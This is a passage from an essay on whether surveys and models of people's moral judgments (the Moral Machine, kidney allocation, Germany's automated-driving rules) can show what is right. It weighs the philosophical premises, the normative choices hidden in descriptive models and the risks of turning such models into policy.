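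Gilbert Harman attacked this comparison in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber concludes that a proton has passed. The proton is part of the best explanation of what she sees, so the trail is evidence for it. Suppose someone sees a gang set fire to a cat and judges the act wrong. Harman argued that the person's psychology and upbringing are enough to explain the judgment, whether or not anything is really wrong. Fitted models seem to support him, because a formula can predict kidney choices from life years, dependents and drinks without any term for which patient ought to get the kidney.

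Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain some judgments. In his example, people think Hitler was depraved because he was. If he hadn't been, he wouldn't have done what he did, and people wouldn't think him depraved. This argument convinces only those who already accept that such deeds show depravity, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts all moral judgments. Everyone else can still ask which judgments would change if the act differed in a way that matters, and which would change merely because the cases were presented in a different order.

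Under this premise, the players' choices are weak evidence in the German dispute. The players had no particular expertise, and the game gave them no way to answer that age shouldn't matter. The commission deliberated for months, but its fourteen members did so together, so their opinions are far from independent. The evidence is better where the two groups agree. Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property, and the players also strongly preferred to save humans over animals.

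### Judgments as votes

The second premise is about who should decide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg appeal to it when they point out that the public pays for public hospitals. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues more generally that when citizens disagree about justice, majority voting respects them by giving each an equal say. With this premise, the conclusion is that the government may forbid X, not that X is wrong, so someone who loses a vote can accept the law and still think it mistaken.

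One worry is that a majority may vote away a minority's rights. Waldron answers that citizens also disagree about what those rights are. A court that settles the matter by five votes to four is still deciding by majority, but among far fewer people. Germany takes the opposite view in its constitution, which protects human dignity even from amendment.

A survey also differs from a vote. Talat and colleagues call deriving moral rules from collected judgments "populism without democracy", because the majority it appeals to never took part in a decision and can't debate the result. Moral Machine players didn't know that anyone might treat their choices as votes on traffic law. Researchers can partly meet this objection by telling participants how they will use the answers, letting them hear arguments, and giving the people affected a way to challenge the outcome.

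On this premise, German voters have authority over German roads, while players from other countries have none. The government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 it brought a bill to parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, under which a car that can't avoid endangering someone's life must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The commission's rules had no democratic authority, because a minister had appointed its members. But a ban that an elected parliament adopts has more authority than any survey, even if most Germans would spare the child.

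### Judgments as what makes acts right

The third premise removes the gap between "is" and "ought" by definition. If being wrong just means that suitably placed people would disapprove, then a correct prediction that they would disapprove of an act shows that the act is wrong. Firth's ideal observer theory is one version of this premise. Contractualists defend another, in which the right principles are those that people would agree to under fair conditions.

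Plato raised a difficulty for views of this kind in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If suitably placed people disapprove of burning a cat because it is wrong, then their judgment isn't what makes it wrong. If it is wrong only because they disapprove, they seem to have no reason to disapprove, and burning cats would be fine if they happened to approve of it.

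Defenders can reply that the cat's pain gives these people a reason. On their view, anyone who vividly imagined the pain would disapprove, and this shared response makes the act wrong. But this requires suitably placed people to respond alike, and Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that Firth had given no guarantee that they would. If some would approve and others wouldn't, the theory yields either no verdict or a different one for each group.

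On this premise, the answer to the German question depends on what people would judge if they were informed and impartial, so neither the players nor the commission settles it. Researchers could explain both sides' arguments to participants and ask them to choose a rule as if they didn't know their own age. Some would probably favor the young because of the argument about whole lives, and others would want the assurance that no car will ever be programmed to treat their lives as worth less. If participants still disagreed after every correction for ignorance and partiality, there would be no right answer about age for a survey to find.

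### Starting from the judgments we have

The fourth premise is the most modest. Nobody can argue about right and wrong without starting from something they believe, and the judgments they are surest of after reflection seem the natural place to start. T. M. Scanlon concluded in 2003 that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method for ethics and that the apparent alternatives are illusory.

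When a principle conflicts with a judgment of a particular case, people using this method change whichever they find less credible on reflection. They then check whether the change causes new conflicts, and continue until their principles and judgments fit together.

Awad and colleagues propose a computational version. Researchers write the principles as logic, formulas or code, and measure the judgments in representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on test cases, which can include simple made-up examples, extreme cases, real cases and simulations. They also choose a measure of fit, such as how often a rule permits what people condemn. If the two conflict, they revise one or the other and test again.

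Their main illustration concerns a rule that gives kidneys to the healthiest patients first. Here is how it might go, with invented numbers:

1. Researchers turn the rule into a program that takes a point off a patient's score for each other illness.
2. They simulate 100 poor and 100 better-off patients who need the same 100 kidneys. The program gives 30 kidneys to poor patients and 70 to the others. It contains no information about wealth, but poverty makes people ill.
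3. In a survey, 90% of people say that wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. This conflicts with the simulation.
4. The researchers revise the rule so that it counts only illnesses that make a transplant less likely to succeed. Now 42 kidneys go to poor patients and 58 to the others.
5. They return to the people surveyed and explain that closing the remaining gap would mean some failed transplants. Most reply that they had only wanted to prevent hospitals from favoring the rich, and they accept the new rule.

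The rule changed in step 4, and people's judgment changed in step 5. They could equally have replied that poor patients have suffered enough from poverty and should not do worse for any reason, and the rule would then have had to change again. The procedure identifies the conflict but doesn't determine whether to revise the rule or the judgment. Always revising the rule would reduce the procedure to an opinion poll, and never revising it would impose a theory on people.

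Step 5 is easy to skip. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, people give up their own judgments, but in the computational version, researchers could mark the public's judgment as "revised" while the public still held it. Awad and colleagues call for collective reflection but acknowledge that the practical steps remain to be worked out.

Test cases for the dispute about age could include ventilators and kidneys as well as cars. Many people accept age as a reason in choosing between kidney patients, so "never choose by age" conflicts with their judgments there too. The rule could be revised to "never use age to decide whom to harm", which would let hospitals consider age when they distribute scarce treatment. Researchers could also ask people who would spare a child whether they would spare a 30-year-old over a 40-year-old. If they wouldn't, they want to protect children rather than favor younger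 people in general, and a narrower exception to rule 9 would fit their view.

### Coherent prejudice

A slaveholder can reach reflective equilibrium if he believes that some people are born to serve and judges every case accordingly, because his principle and his judgments don't conflict. Singer raised this kind of worry in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974). He suspected that many of our judgments come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped groups to survive. He preferred to set aside judgments of particular cases and start from principles that are as close to self-evident as possible. Brandt made a related objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He argued that fitting beliefs together makes them more credible only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that otherwise a coherent set of moral beliefs is no better than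 a coherent piece of fiction.

Daniels replied in 1979 by distinguishing narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow kind includes only a person's principles and judgments. The wide kind adds background theories, such as theories of what persons are and how societies work, which need support independent of the judgments in question. It also requires the person to consider the best arguments for rival principles. The slaveholder must now reconcile his principle with biology and history, and he can no longer say that the people he enslaves are incapable of governing their own lives.

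Daniels also replied to Brandt that it was unfair to demand an account of how moral judgment works at the outset. We trust our eyes partly because we have a theory of how vision works, but scientists had to rely on their eyes for centuries before they had that theory. The principles Singer considers self-evident, such as "everyone's interests count equally", are themselves considered judgments, though very general ones. Singer has to explain why they deserve more trust than firm judgments about particular cases.

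This reply works against prejudices that rest on false beliefs, but not against a slaveholder who has his facts right and doesn't care what happens to the people he enslaves. His critics need a moral argument, and he may reject its premises.

Research on judgment, such as the experiments on order effects, can serve as background theory. But Berker's objection still applies, so discounting a judgment because of what caused it requires a moral premise.

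### Normative choices inside a descriptive model

A model needs none of these premises to describe people's judgments accurately. Even so, researchers can't build one without making some normative choices, or at least choices with normative consequences. Suppose that 1,000 people have these opinions about a car that must hit either a younger or an older person: 400 would spare the younger one, 100 would spare the older one, and 500 think that age shouldn't matter. If those 500 had to choose, they would answer haphazardly, with 300 picking the younger person and 200 the older. This table shows how the result depends on what the researchers do. (All the numbers are invented.)

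| What the researchers do | What they report |
|---|---|
| Make everyone choose a person to spare | 70% would spare the younger |
| Offer "age shouldn't matter" as an answer | 50% say age shouldn't matter, 40% would spare the younger and 10% the older |
| Make everyone choose, repeat the questions, and drop the 500 who contradict themselves | 80% would spare the younger |
| Fit a model, then remove age as a bias | Neither is favored |

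Each figure is a correct result of its procedure. The third comes from treating the 500 people's answers as noise, although they hold a definite view that the survey didn't let them express. The fourth is based on the assumption that a preference for the young is an error. That would be reasonable if the participants rejected age as a reason, but the 400 who would spare the younger person don't.

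Researchers must also decide whom to ask. For a German traffic law, they might ask German voters, everyone who uses German roads, or the older people who would bear the extra risk. Averaging the answers can favor a different policy than taking a vote. Awad and colleagues warn that most researchers in this field come from rich, Western countries, and that their first choices of people and conflicts to study could shape the tools they build. The results also depend on which features the survey describes. The commission held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved bystanders, and a survey that mentions only ages can't show whether the public agrees.

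Researchers also choose how to measure fit. A rule that wrongly permits ten acts and a rule that wrongly forbids ten may be equally accurate, but the first may get people killed while the second only causes delays. Reporting a single accuracy figure treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Researchers can't avoid all such choices, but they can state them and report how the result changes under the alternatives.

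### How a description can turn into a policy

A hospital that treats a model of past judgments as a guide to right ones can perpetuate an old prejudice. Suppose surgeons used to pass over patients with intellectual disabilities for kidney transplants because they expected the transplants to fail. A model trained on their choices will rank such patients low. Few of them will then get kidneys, so the hospital will collect little evidence that could show the surgeons were wrong. Even if younger surgeons think differently, the model will keep ranking patients the old way until someone retrains it. As Talat and colleagues point out, such a model can at best reproduce the judgments of a particular population at the time researchers collected the data. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has depended on people who dissented from the majority of their day.

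A company or hospital can also present its own decision as a measurement. A carmaker that programs its cars to spare the young might say that it is only doing what 70% of people want. That leaves out the decisions to force a choice in the survey and to follow the result. Talat and colleagues worry that nobody is accountable for verdicts produced this way. The people who supplied the original judgments don't control how they are used, and the company can attribute the decision to them. Awad and colleagues describe a similar temptation for a judge who consults a program about bail and can blame it if the decision becomes controversial. A patient who is refused a kidney is entitled to know who chose the model and why its verdict should count.

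The third risk is that people adjust their judgments to the model and researchers then collect those judgments as new data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a hospital's staff favor a certain rule, so the model recommends it. Each year a fifth of those who disagree come to accept the recommendation, and the researchers survey everyone again. Support rises to 68% after one year and about 87% after five. The growing agreement looks like confirmation, though nobody has heard a new argument. The assumption that some people would drift toward the majority fits the results of Chen and colleagues' study of Reddit stories.

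Researchers can limit a model's influence on the moral judgments it is supposed to measure by recording people's judgments before showing them the model's output, and by keeping a comparison group that never sees it. They should also keep the original data. If the two groups' judgments diverge, the model is probably changing people's opinions.

### When experts leave the public out

Experts who ignore public judgment rely on their own judgments instead, which can also be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to review all the information, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and are prone to groupthink. When experts' values differ from the community's, the experts are not always right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results for ethics professors are another reason for modesty about expert judgment.

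Eight of the fourteen members of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving were professors and two were car company executives. The commission heard outside experts and took test drives, but its account of its procedure includes no survey of the public. It concluded that manufacturers face no special liability risk if they do everything that can reasonably be expected to make their systems safe. That may well be correct, but people who might be hit by the cars have different interests from people who sell them, and a commission should hear from both.

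Ignoring the public also causes practical problems. If people dislike a car's rules so much that they refuse to ride in it, the car can't prevent any accidents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that patients who help to plan a service can identify problems before they arise. Patients on dialysis already know how painful it is, probably better than most ethicists do. Experts can also inform the public. Awad and colleagues observe that most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long a patient can survive on it, and that telling them might bring their views closer to those of experts.

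Public judgment can be most useful where the experts have not reached a conclusion. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Awad and colleagues suggest that findings about people's judgments might break ties between opposing moral views. Moral Machine players strongly preferred to save more lives, and a legislator who thinks the public should decide such questions could reasonably give that preference some weight.

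The commission did reach a conclusion about age, and the percentage of people who would spare the child gives it little reason to reconsider. Researchers could give it more reason by asking people why they would spare the child. Some might say that children are cute, which the commission can ignore. Others might say that the older person has already had the years that the child would lose. The commission ought to answer that argument regardless of how many people make it.
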